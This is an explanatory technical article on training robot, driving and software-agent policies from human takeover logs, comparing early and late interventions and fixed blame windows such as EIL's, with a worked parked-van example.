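# Early and late human takeovers, and which states a learning system marks as bad

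## What a takeover reveals about a policy's mistakes

Many robots, cars and software agents are supervised by a person who can take control. For example, a safety driver may turn the wheel of a test car, or an operator may guide a robot arm out of a bad grasp. Researchers train systems on records of these takeovers so that people need to step in less often. To do this, they have to decide which of the system's earlier steps to treat as bad, and the right answer depends on when the person stepped in. Some people take control when they foresee trouble, before anything has gone wrong, while others act only once an error is obvious.

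A *policy* is the learned rule that chooses the system's action in each situation. The *supervisor* is the person (in many experiments, a simulated stand-in) who watches the policy and can take control from it. A *takeover* is the moment the supervisor takes control, also called an intervention or disengagement.

### States, actions and values

The usual model divides time into steps. At each step the system is in some state s, and the policy π picks an action a with probability π(a | s). In a driving experiment in *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), the policy received seven numbers: the car's distance from the median, its heading and speed, the distances to both edges of the lane, and the distance to the next obstacle in each of two lanes. It output a steering angle and a speed. Strictly, those seven numbers are only an observation of the state, and the human driver could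 see more.

Add a rule for how one state leads to the next, and a reward, which is a number that scores each step, and the result is a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy so that it collects more reward over time. Most of them rely on a value function, an estimate of the total reward still to come. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the standard form:

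V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The function Q(s, a) is the same expected sum, except that the first action is fixed as a and the policy chooses every action after that.

Suppose the only reward is −1 for leaving the road, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the policy will leave the road in 40 steps, its current state has a value of −0.99⁴⁰, or about −0.67. If a competent driver takes over in that same state, the value is 0 because the car stays on the road. Whether a state is bad therefore depends on who drives from there.

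Training from takeovers often uses no reward. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, assume that the learner receives no reward. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, instead learn a cost function that scores how bad each state and action is, and their policy picks the action with the lowest cost. The exact scores matter little, as long as acceptable steps score below a threshold and bad ones score above it.

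### What a takeover log offers

The oldest way to train a policy from people is behavioural cloning, which fits the policy to recordings of an expert at work. Small errors carry the system into states the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to follow and makes more errors. In the standard analysis, the total error can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, reduces this to linear growth by having the expert name the right action in states the policy itself reached. People find this hard to do well when the task is driving, because they must say how they would steer without feeling the car respond. Kelly and colleagues instead let the human driver take the wheel whenever the car left the states the driver judged safe, and keep it until the car was safe again. They added only the driver's own actions to the training data.

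That leaves most of the log unused, as Spencer and colleagues pointed out. Picture their example of a supervisor watching a rally car, who takes over as the car starts to skid off the track, recovers it and hands control back. The episode offers three things to learn from:

- *Corrective actions*: what the supervisor does between taking control and handing it back. The policy can copy these.
- Steps to mark as bad, which the method looks for just before the takeover.
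- The unbroken stretch before that, when the supervisor watched and let the policy carry on. Spencer and colleagues treat these steps as good enough, even where the supervisor would have steered differently.

Some methods only copy the corrections, while others mark a fixed stretch before the takeover as bad (a *blame window*). Luo and colleagues assign a reward of −1 to the step just before the takeover and 0 to every other step.

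Spencer and colleagues explicitly assume that the supervisor takes over as soon as the policy leaves the good-enough region, and never earlier. Under this assumption, the takeover also shows when the error occurred. If the supervisor takes over earlier or later, the system misplaces the boundary between "good enough" and "bad" states.

### A car, a parked van and three supervisors

For example, a self-driving car is approaching a parked van, and its policy runs at ten steps per second. At step 20 the policy begins to steer wrongly. The step of this first wrong action is the *error onset*. The deviation is too slight for an observer to see before step 30. Correct steering can still save the car up to step 50, the *point of no return*. At step 60 the car leaves the road, which is the *failure*, the outcome the supervisor wants to prevent.

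Three supervisors watch this same drive. The first takes over at step 15 because the van looks too close. This is an *anticipatory takeover*, made before any error is visible because the supervisor expects trouble. The other two make *reactive takeovers*, which come after the error has become visible. One takes over at step 35, half a second after the error could first be seen, and the other at step 48. The *delay* is the number of steps from error onset to takeover.

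| Takeover at step | Delay | Wrong steps in the log | Steps left before the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | none (5 steps before onset) | none | 35 |
| 35 | 15 steps | 20 to 34 | 15 |
| 48 | 28 steps | 20 to 47 | 2 |

In a second episode with the same road and van, the policy would have steered correctly and passed safely. The first supervisor cannot know that and still takes over at step 15. Up to that point the policy has done exactly what it did in the first episode, so the two logs can be identical even though only the first episode's takeover prevented a crash.

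### What the log leaves out

The takeover step is the only time the log records, and it is fairly reliable. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers they analysed that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the log registered the switch to manual. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, less than one step in the van example.

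The most dangerous moment often comes after that step, however, while the supervisor is driving. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the supervisor took over. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than it had in the five seconds before. The first corrective actions may therefore take place in states that a policy should never enter. Spencer and colleagues allow for this by also counting the opening part of a correction as bad.

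The onset of the error is much harder to infer. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. They then trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function to assess what the people had reacted to. Compared with the best available action, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. The takeovers differed in the steps that led up to them, during which the value had stopped rising or had begun to fall. The choice of measure may partly explain this result, since an expert's value function gives little penalty to any error that an expert could still repair. In the van example, it would show almost nothing wrong until step 50. The study is also small, and a stalled robot arm is a different kind of problem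 from a car drifting off the road.

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026), people supervising simulated cars reacted late without being told to. Sometimes they missed the moment to take over, sometimes they waited to see whether a car that was slowly going wrong would recover, and sometimes they took over too late to prevent a crash. The delay therefore varies between takeovers, so subtracting a typical reaction time will not show when the mistake began.

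Finding the point of no return requires knowing what a good driver could still have done, which no log contains. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) estimates this point in a driving simulator. When a collision looms, a program first predicts whether full braking along the planned path would avoid it. If so, the policy keeps control. If not, the program tries shifting the path sideways and, at junctions, changing the speed, and an expert program takes over if one of these plans would still avoid the collision. The estimate is limited because the prediction assumes that other road users do not react. The list of plans may also omit one that would have worked, which would place the point of no return too early.

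What would have happened without the takeover must also be inferred, because the takeover prevented it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, the self-driving car company, did this for 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in 2019. After an operator switched the automation off, engineers simulated what the same version of the software would have done from the car's recorded position and speed. They then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with anyone else's recorded path. If the simulated car slowed down where the real one had not, a driver behind might have braked in response, so when engineers found an overlap, they replaced the recorded path with a model of human collision avoidance.

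In simulation, 29 of the switch-offs led to contact, and more than 99.9% did not. These figures cover every switch-off, and few had anything to do with safety, so they don't measure how often a worried operator was wrong. They do show that a takeover alone is a weak sign of coming failure. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

People also take over for reasons that involve no error. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems. Some described stepping in to avoid a possible collision before the car could perform the manoeuvre, as the first supervisor does at the van. Others mentioned embarrassment in front of other drivers, uneasy passengers, being in a hurry, or liking to drive. Wang and Zhou had to remove this kind of noise by hand, excluding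 takeovers that led into a turn, an intentional lane change or a stop at a red light, or had an unclear context. They kept 6,206 of their 16,446 clips.

### Two ways to blame the wrong steps

One mistake is to mark a *harmless precursor* as bad. This is a state that often comes before trouble but from which the policy would have carried on safely. A learner that marks the ten steps before each takeover as bad will mark steps 5 to 14 in the second episode, even though the policy steered correctly in all of them. Each of those steps has a parked van ahead, so a policy trained on enough such labels may learn to avoid parked vans.

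Automatic supervisors can make the same error. Zhong and colleagues replayed several takeover rules on identical simulated drives without carrying out any takeovers, so they knew how each drive would end. In drives that ended in a collision, they counted an alarm as well timed if it came in the two seconds before the collision. Their own rule had a precision of 0.82, compared with 0.51 for the best older rule, which predicts collisions by assuming that everyone keeps a constant speed. In drives without a collision, the older rules raised alarms two to three times as often as theirs.

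The opposite mistake is to miss the steps that caused the failure. With the takeover at step 48, the same ten-step rule marks steps 38 to 47 and leaves out steps 20 to 37. If the learner also treats every unmarked step as good enough, it accepts 18 steps of wrong steering. The corrections do not make up for this. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns how to avoid the tree but may never learn to stay on the path. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that when a driver slams on the brakes right before a collision, it would be far better for the policy to avoid the situation than to copy the braking.

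An early takeover can also hide the cause by preventing it. In the first episode, the log from the supervisor who acts at step 15 contains no wrong steering. The policy still has the fault that would have appeared at step 20, but there is no sign of it in the data. Cai and colleagues, whose supervisors see a forecast of the car's path and step in before it reaches danger, note that the states in such data differ substantially from those the policy would visit on its own. The corrections are also less useful. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, observe that an expert who takes over too early may spend a long time demonstrating what the policy already does reliably.

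Both mistakes can come from one takeover. When the supervisor takes over at step 15 of the first episode, the ten-step rule marks ten correct steps as bad and misses every wrong one. Pooling logs from several supervisors adds a contradiction, because the first supervisor's log marks the state at step 12 as bad and the other two mark it as good enough. Spencer and colleagues saw inconsistency stall learning in a simulated racing game, where the stand-in supervisor often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Their method and that of Kelly and colleagues both learned quickly at first, then stopped improving.

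## Telling early takeovers from late ones

A takeover log records the step at which the supervisor took control, but rarely the reason. Readers have to infer whether a takeover was anticipatory or reactive from how the policy was doing just before it and what the supervisor did first afterwards. Knowing how fast people can react also helps.

### How long drivers take to react

Many studies measure reaction time from an alert. Dixit and colleagues (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed system failures reported for self-driving test cars in California. Test drivers took manual control after a mean of 0.83 seconds at Google (165 cases) and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz (487 cases). These times exclude perception, because the car had already alerted the driver. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cite an analysis of 520 cases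 where the mean response time to a request ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. The times usually have a long tail of slow responses, so the mean is a poor guide to any one takeover.

Supervisors who take over on their own initiative often get no alert. In many of their real-road takeovers, Wang and Zhou had nothing earlier to measure from, so they timed everything from the switch to manual. To measure a delay properly, an experimenter has to cause the error and know when it began. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes an experiment in which a sudden crosswind pushed cars out of their lane. Drivers who were supervising the automation took 1.27 seconds on average to steer in response, compared with 0.69 seconds for drivers who were already steering.

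Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, varied how serious the error was. Twenty people supervised a simulated car as it drove round a bend, with instructions to keep it on the road. On every trial the experimenters added a constant error to the steering without warning. The strongest error would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 seconds and the weakest in almost 20. People did not respond after a fixed time. For every extra second available, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to take over. For drivers with no second task, the average was roughly:

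time left at takeover = 0.33 + 0.36 × time available at error onset (in seconds)

One explanation is that drivers add up what they see going wrong, so that a small drift has to last longer before they act.

In the van example, the car leaves the road 4 seconds after the error onset at step 20. The formula gives 1.77 seconds left at takeover, which puts the average takeover at step 42. The standard deviation is about 30% of the time left, or 5 steps, so takeovers at steps 35 and 48 are both ordinary. Running the formula backwards from these takeovers gives poor estimates of the onset, step 0 for the first and step 36 for the second instead of step 20. Knowing the supervisor would help only a little, since 61% of the variability came from differences between one driver's own responses and 35% from differences between drivers.

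Reaction times are more useful for ruling out a reaction to the drift than for confirming one. If a log reader can find out some other way when the car visibly began to drift, a takeover 0.2 seconds later is probably anticipatory, because few people can see a problem, decide and act that quickly. But a takeover two seconds after the drift began may still have been a response to the parked van.

These experiments also provide little evidence about anticipatory takeovers, because researchers usually exclude them from the analysis. Mole and colleagues removed the 2.5% of trials in which the driver took over before the error began. That share would probably differ on a real road, where drivers do not expect an error every 15 seconds and must watch for more than a bend. Mole and colleagues also regard their estimates of how often drivers would react too late as a best case, since their drivers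 had practice, no traffic and few visual distractions.

### Stalled progress before the takeover

All eight participants in the Q-OIL study by Teegavarapu and colleagues were familiar with operating robots remotely, and they supervised the simulated arm while it was still learning. Over about 2,000 attempts, they controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the 200,000 steps.

Their takeovers tended to follow stalled progress rather than an unusually bad action. The researchers measured progress as the rise in the state's value over the last k steps:

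progress = V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ)

V\* is the value function of the study's reference policy, sₜ is the current state, and sₜ₋ₖ is the state k steps earlier. The pattern held for every participant and every task.

The researchers turned this into a rule for simulated supervisors. When progress falls below a threshold δ, the supervisor takes over with probability α, and otherwise with probability β. They tried every k from 1 to 32 and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the single pair that best predicted the human takeovers across all tasks and participants. On data they had held back, the rule did better than chance and better than a rule based on how bad the current action was:

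| Rule | Share of predicted takeovers that were real | Share of real takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

The progress rule is about twice as precise as guessing, but more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms. People often watch a stalled robot for a while, and the rule does not predict at which stalled step they will lose patience. It also misses about two in five takeovers, some of which may have been anticipatory.

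For the study's best-known result, four people supervised six learning algorithms on two of the tasks, for 48 runs in total, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. They then repeated the comparison with simulated supervisors. The progress rule produced the same order as the human supervisors, a rank correlation of 1.0, and the other two rules agreed less well. A random ordering of six algorithms would match the human one with a probability of 1 in 720. However, this is one ranking from four people, and two of the algorithms failed to learn in the time allowed, so the order of those two may mean little. Three others are closely related: the team's own method, a version with one part removed, and a baseline that is the same method with its bonus set to zero. The result supports using the progress rule to compare algorithms in simulation, but it is weaker evidence about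 why any one person took over.

The instructions may also explain part of the finding. The study asked participants to step in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. Asking them to prevent damage instead might have produced earlier takeovers, with less stalling beforehand.

In a log, stalled or falling progress before a takeover is evidence that the takeover was reactive. Steady progress suggests that it was anticipatory or unrelated to an error. The measure of progress has to suit the task. In the parked van example, a good driver's value function would hardly change before step 50, so using it would make all three takeovers look early. Distance from the correct path works better. The car is visibly off that path from step 30, so this measure shows a decline before the takeovers at steps 35 and 48 but not before the one at step 15.

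### Takeovers made on a forecast

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the supervisor decides whether to take over before seeing the robot's action in the current state. In its example, a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and the person takes over because they expect the arm to break the jar. If the jar were plastic, they would be less likely to take over, even with the same forecast, because less is at stake.

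The model gives the probability of a takeover as

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the supervisor's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The expected value of the robot's action comes from the supervisor's *mental model*, meaning their belief about what the robot will do. c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 0 and c is 1. If they expect the robot's action to be worth −3 (glass), the probability of a takeover is Φ(2), or 98%. If they expect −0.5 (plastic), it is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. The full model averages this probability over the actions the supervisor might take.

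A learner doesn't know these values, but it can use action probabilities instead. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the supervisor is more likely to choose actions with higher values, and that the difference between two actions' values equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The method can therefore train two neural networks together from the logged data, one for the robot's policy and one for the supervisor's mental model. It also learns from steps without a takeover, which suggest that the supervisor expected the robot to do well enough.

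Ten people tested the model by supervising a real robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole. They controlled the arm roughly 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always predicting no takeover. Each participant had a basis for a forecast, having watched the robot attempt the task three times before starting, whereas in the Q-OIL study the policy was changing as people watched. Each study's conditions therefore favoured its own explanation, and neither study tested the other's rule. Q-OIL's comparison was with a rule based on how bad the robot's current action is, not on what the supervisor expects.

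Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two weaknesses. Their model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent a person who waits to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that the supervisor's mental model is accurate. At the van, the first supervisor sees the same scene at step 15 in both episodes and makes the same forecast, which is wrong in the second episode.

A log reader can check which account fits better if the log has enough takeovers by one person. The takeovers are probably forecasts if the first supervisor takes over near most parked vans, whether or not the car has begun to drift, and probably reactions if the supervisor takes over there only after a drift. The log must also include the drives past parked vans in which nobody took over.

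### When people interrupt software agents

People who supervise software also take over both early and late. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people completing 400 tasks on websites with an AI agent. The participants often stepped in after a visible error, such as a click on the wrong element, or when the agent kept repeating a useless action. But they sometimes stopped the agent before it had made a mistake, especially if the mistake would be hard to undo or an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

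The researchers sorted the participants into four groups. The first hardly ever intervened. The second intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. The third took over often and kept trading control with the agent. The fourth stepped in earlier and briefly before handing control back. "Late" here means close to the end of the task. A person who steps in at the ninth of ten actions may be reacting instantly to an error in the eighth, so these groups do not show who takes longest to react.

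Even with this information, takeovers were hard to predict. Guo and colleagues' best model classified 85.3% of steps correctly, the same accuracy it would have had by never predicting a takeover. It did find some takeovers, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.30. The test set had only 251 steps, about 37 of them takeovers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers far more people. It reports on Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where a "turn" is one stretch of work by the agent. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users have less need to interrupt because they check each action before it runs, while experienced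 users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

A user who rejects a proposed action stops it before it can do any harm, while a user who lets everything run can stop only what has already started. The same person may therefore look early in one session and late in the next because the permission setting changed, so a log reader needs to know which setting was on. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced a change to that setting on most of its plans, so that the agent works for longer without asking. Users had already been approving 97% of permission requests. The interruption figures predate the change, and the share of reactive interruptions may have risen since.

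The reasons for interrupting are harder to use. In the largest group, 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. This category combines context, which can come before an error, with corrections, which come after one. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much, which resembles the stalled robot arm. In 7% the user already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude sorted the interruptions, and the researchers couldn't check the sorting against the conversations because privacy rules kept them from reading them.

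### Two cues from the first moments of a correction

Zhao and colleagues, in TimelyDAgger, look at what happens just after the takeover. In their system the robot asks for help. It measures how far its internal signals are from those it produced on successful demonstrations, and calls an expert when the difference passes a threshold. The expert then finishes the task. To learn whether it called too early or too late, the system makes these comparisons:

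1. It records the expert's first few actions. It also gives the policy the same observations and records what the policy would have done, though only the expert's actions move the robot.
2. It compares the robot's motion just before the takeover with the expert's first motion. If the expert undoes that motion by more than a set tolerance, the takeover was late.
3. If there was no such reversal, it compares the expert's actions with the ones the policy would have taken. If they stay close throughout, the takeover was early.
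4. In all other cases it draws no conclusion.

The reversal takes priority because a policy can make a mistake and still predict the right actions to recover from it. Those actions would match the expert's, even though the expert had to undo something. The system lowers the threshold after a late call, so that the robot asks sooner next time, and raises the threshold after an early one. It multiplies the threshold by e^(−β) to lower it or e^β to raise it, where β sets the size of the change. With β at 0.1, the threshold falls by about 10% or rises by about 11%.

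Zhao and colleagues judged this by the quality of the data they collected and of the policies they trained on it. Both improved on the two tasks they tested, but those results don't show how often each cue was right. The simulations also used a program in place of the expert, and people behave less consistently than a program.

The reversal cue can miss a late takeover when there is no motion to undo, such as when a robot arm has stalled. Takeovers in the Q-OIL study typically followed stalls. The cue can also mislabel an early takeover as late. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the trained policy often solved a task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. A person who prefers the left may back the arm out of a good approach from the right.

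Agreement between the policy and the expert can be misleading after an error that leaves nothing to reverse. If the robot has dropped an object, for example, the expert and the policy may both reach down to pick it up. Because their actions match and the expert reverses nothing, the system would classify the takeover as early even though it came after the drop.

Disagreement also doesn't reliably rule out an early takeover, because people's corrections are noisy. In the Q-OIL study, 30.1% of corrections left the robot further from finishing the task than it was when the person took over. The expert in TimelyDAgger responds to a call and may see no reason to do anything different, but someone who takes over unasked usually does want to do something different. In a log of unasked takeovers, even a very early one may therefore show no agreement.

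### Applying the cues at the parked van

Suppose the system compares the first five steps after each takeover:

| Takeover in the first episode | Reversal? | Would the policy have done the same? | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 15, supervisor keeps to the correct path | no | yes | early | anticipatory |
| Step 15, supervisor brakes and swings wide | possibly | no | late, or no conclusion | anticipatory |
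| Step 35 | yes, but small | no | late, or no conclusion | reactive |
| Step 48 | yes, and large | no | late | reactive |

The cues work well at step 48, and at step 15 if the supervisor keeps to the correct path. They work less well when a nervous supervisor swings wide of the van, because braking and steering away look like undoing a mistake. Checking progress as well helps here. At step 15 the car is still on the correct path, so there is no mistake to undo and the takeover is probably anticipatory. At step 35 the car is visibly off its path, which suggests a late takeover even if the steering correction is too small to exceed the tolerance.

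Neither cue measures the length of the delay, so the takeovers at steps 35 and 48 can both be classified as late even though the second delay is nearly twice as long.

The number of steps compared also matters. With five steps, the system would label the takeover at step 15 early in both episodes. With ten, the comparison runs to step 24. The policy and the supervisor would then stop agreeing in the first episode, where the policy would begin to steer wrongly at step 20, but would keep agreeing in the second, where the policy would have passed the van safely. A longer comparison can separate two drives that were identical until the takeover, but only if the supervisor stays close to the path the policy would have taken. Once the supervisor swings wide, the policy is responding to states it might never have reached on its own.

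For takeovers where the evidence conflicts, a researcher can leave the type undecided or ask supervisors to grade their own delay.

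## Marking a fixed stretch before the takeover as bad

Many logs lack the evidence needed to tell when each error happened. A simpler approach marks a stretch of the same length before every takeover as bad, whatever made the supervisor step in. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues proposed this in *Learning from Interventions* (2020) and called it Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Their longer 2021 paper added proofs and another experiment.

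### How EIL sorts the steps

EIL splits an episode at the takeover. The policy drives before it and the supervisor drives after it, and two fractions decide which steps count as bad:

- αL is the share of the policy's stretch, counting back from the takeover, that EIL marks as bad. This is the blame window.
- αE is the share of the supervisor's stretch, counting forward from the takeover, that EIL also marks as bad.

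Suppose the policy drives for 60 steps and the supervisor for the next 20. With αL = 0.25 and αE = 0.1, EIL treats the first 45 steps as good enough and the next 15 as bad, along with the supervisor's first two. All 20 of the supervisor's steps also go into a corrective set for the policy to copy. The supervisor's first two steps are therefore marked as both bad and corrective. These labels are consistent because the car is in a bad state, but the supervisor's action is still the best way out of it.

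Each set puts a condition on the cost function C(s, a), and the policy always picks the action with the lowest cost. (Spencer and colleagues write the cost as Q, but unlike Q in reinforcement learning, it does not add up future rewards.) B is the threshold between good enough and bad, and a′ is any action other than the one the supervisor took.

| Set | Condition | Loss for each step |
|---|---|---|
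| Good enough | C(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, C(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | C(s, a) > B | max(0, B − C(s, a)) |
| Corrective | C(s, a) < C(s, a′) for every a′ | sum over a′ of max(0, C(s, a) − C(s, a′)) |

EIL uses hinge losses, which are zero while a condition holds and grow with the size of the violation. A plain count of broken conditions would be hard to minimise, because a small change in the cost function usually leaves the count unchanged. With B set to 0, as in the experiments, a good-enough step with a cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 to the loss, and a bad step with a cost of −0.3 adds 0.3. A bad step with a cost of 0.2 adds nothing, because its cost is already above B. For a corrective step, suppose the supervisor steered left, and the costs are 0.1 for left, −0.2 for straight on and 0.5 for right. The loss is 0.3, because the cost of left is 0.3 higher than the cost of straight on.

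The total loss is the sum for the good-enough and bad steps, plus λ times the sum for the corrective steps, with λ set to 1 in the experiments. This loss is also zero if every cost equals B exactly, in which case the cost function does not rank the steps at all. A small margin on each side of the threshold would rule that out.

In each round of training, the current policy drives and the supervisor takes over where necessary. EIL then sorts the new steps into the three sets, adds them to all the earlier data and fits the cost function again. Spencer and colleagues prove that at least one policy in the sequence has an expected loss of no more than ε + γ on the states it reaches itself. ε is the average loss of the best single cost function chosen in hindsight, and γ is the average regret, meaning how much worse the successive cost functions did than that one. For suitably bowl-shaped losses,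 γ shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate.

Copying the corrections alone offers no such guarantee. But the proof is only about how well the policy fits the labels. If the window marks harmless states before the takeover as bad, a policy with a low loss will avoid them.

### Why 15 steps

The experiments used a one-tenth scale car with a laser scanner and a map of its surroundings. At each step, the car's policy chose among 64 paths, each 15 steps (about 3 metres) long, and carried out only the first step of the chosen path. The cost of a path was a weighted sum of a constant and four measurements averaged along the path: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it bent, how far it stayed from obstacles and how far it strayed from the planned route.

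Spencer and colleagues set αL so that the window covered the last 15 steps before the takeover, the same length as a path. They reasoned that the car has usually been planning towards a bad state for about that long when it arrives there. The mistake is choosing a path that ends in the wall, which the car does some 15 steps before reaching the wall. They also considered the supervisor's reaction time but judged it much shorter than the planning horizon. By their figures, a few hundred steps took about a minute, so 15 steps lasted roughly three seconds.

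Marking the 15 steps before a takeover as bad fits poorly with EIL's assumption about timing. If the supervisor takes over as soon as the policy leaves the good-enough region, only the last step or so should be bad. A 15-step window makes sense if the policy's plan is already wrong while the car's position is still good enough, but then the right length depends on how the policy plans. This argument doesn't justify using 15 steps for a policy that looks 5 steps ahead, or for one that turns camera images directly into steering.

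They set αE to 0, because a skilled driver recovers quickly. They also report that badly chosen fractions lower EIL's performance only gradually, towards that of HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues' method, which copies corrections and ignores everything else. This may be partly because the cost function has only five weights to adjust. A large neural network could fit the wrong labels much more closely.

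### Results on the small car

In simulation, a stand-in supervisor took over whenever the policy's action exceeded a cost threshold, which guaranteed that its timing fit EIL's assumption. EIL needed fewer supervisor steps and fewer total steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behavioural cloning to learn to drive along a hallway and round a sharp corner. It learned faster with a moderate threshold than with a very strict or very lenient one.

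Spencer and colleagues then repeated the corner experiment with the real car and a human supervisor. They told the supervisor to take over as consistently as possible to avoid collisions and jerky steering. They counted the steps each method needed before the car reliably avoided collisions. After 24 rounds of 70 steps, they also measured jerkiness (the total change in steering angle) and the average distance to obstacles.

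| Driver | Supervisor steps needed | All steps needed | Jerkiness | Distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Behavioural cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

On the real car, EIL no longer saved data. It needed 39% more supervisor steps than HG-DAgger and twice as many steps overall (16 rounds against 8), but its driving was 38% less jerky. HG-DAgger's training data consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries, and its car weaved round the corner. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches where the supervisor did not intervene, and from the swerves just before takeovers.

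The extra supervisor steps don't fully explain the smoothness, because Spencer and colleagues measured jerkiness after the same 24 rounds for both methods. The result doesn't separate the effect of the bad labels from that of the good-enough labels, since HG-DAgger uses neither. It also comes from one corner and one well-briefed supervisor. Jerkiness is only part of driving well, and the smoothest car, trained by behavioural cloning, never learned to avoid collisions.

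### A 15-step window at the parked van

In the van example, the policy begins to steer wrongly at step 20. A 15-step window gives these labels:

| Takeover at step | Steps marked bad | Faulty steps among them | Faulty steps in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 to 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 | 20 to 34 | 15 | 15 |
| 48 | 33 to 47 | 15 | 28 |

The takeover at step 35 gets perfect labels because its delay happens to equal the length of the window. For the takeover at step 15, the window marks only correct driving as bad and leaves no steps in the log to count as good enough. For the takeover at step 48, all the marked steps are faulty, but the window misses faulty steps 20 to 32.

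EIL puts those 13 steps in the good-enough set, so training lowers the cost of steering towards the edge of the road. Adding the log from the takeover at step 35, where the same steps are marked bad, raises the cost back towards the threshold. The policy then learns little about the first 1.3 seconds of the drift, when it would have been easiest to correct.

### The arithmetic of a fixed window

The same calculation works for any window of w steps and any positive delay d, if every step from error onset to takeover is faulty and the log reaches back at least w steps. With a takeover at step t, the marked steps run from t − w to t − 1 and the faulty ones from t − d to t − 1. Both stretches end at the same step, so the shorter one lies entirely inside the longer, and they share min(w, d) steps. Dividing by the length of each stretch gives

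share of marked steps that are faulty = min(w, d) / w = min(1, d/w)

share of faulty steps that the window marks = min(w, d) / d = min(1, w/d)

At least one of these is always 100%, and both are 100% only when w = d. Lengthening the window to 30 steps would mark every faulty step before both reactive takeovers, but half of the steps marked before the takeover at step 35 would be harmless.

The number of wrong labels is |w − d|, the difference between the window length w and the delay d. For an anticipatory takeover, all w marked steps are wrong, so d counts as 0. The total over many takeovers is smallest when w is the median delay. For the three supervisors at the van, the delays are 0, 15 and 28 steps. Suppose the recordings also covered two seconds of correct driving before step 0, so that longer windows fit before the takeover at step 15. The best window is 15 steps, which gives 28 wrong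 labels in total, while windows of 10 or 20 steps would each give 33.

This treats the two kinds of wrong label as equally harmful. If accepting a faulty step is three times as harmful as marking a harmless one as bad, the best window is long enough to cover the delay in three-quarters of takeovers, which is 28 steps for these three supervisors. In the longer recordings, this window marks 28 harmless steps as bad at the anticipatory takeover (13 of them from before step 0) and 13 more at the takeover at step 35.

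No window length can remove the effect of anticipatory takeovers. If a quarter of the takeovers in a log are anticipatory, at least a quarter of the marked steps will be harmless. A shorter window marks fewer of these harmless steps, but they still make up at least a quarter of the total.

A fixed window also works poorly for reactive takeovers when the errors differ in severity. At ten steps per second, the formula from the steering experiment by Mole and colleagues predicts an average delay of about 11 steps for their strongest error and about 120 for their weakest. A 15-step window would fit the strongest error fairly well but would mark only an eighth of the faulty steps for the weakest. A policy trained on such labels might learn to avoid sudden swerves but still drift slowly out of its lane.

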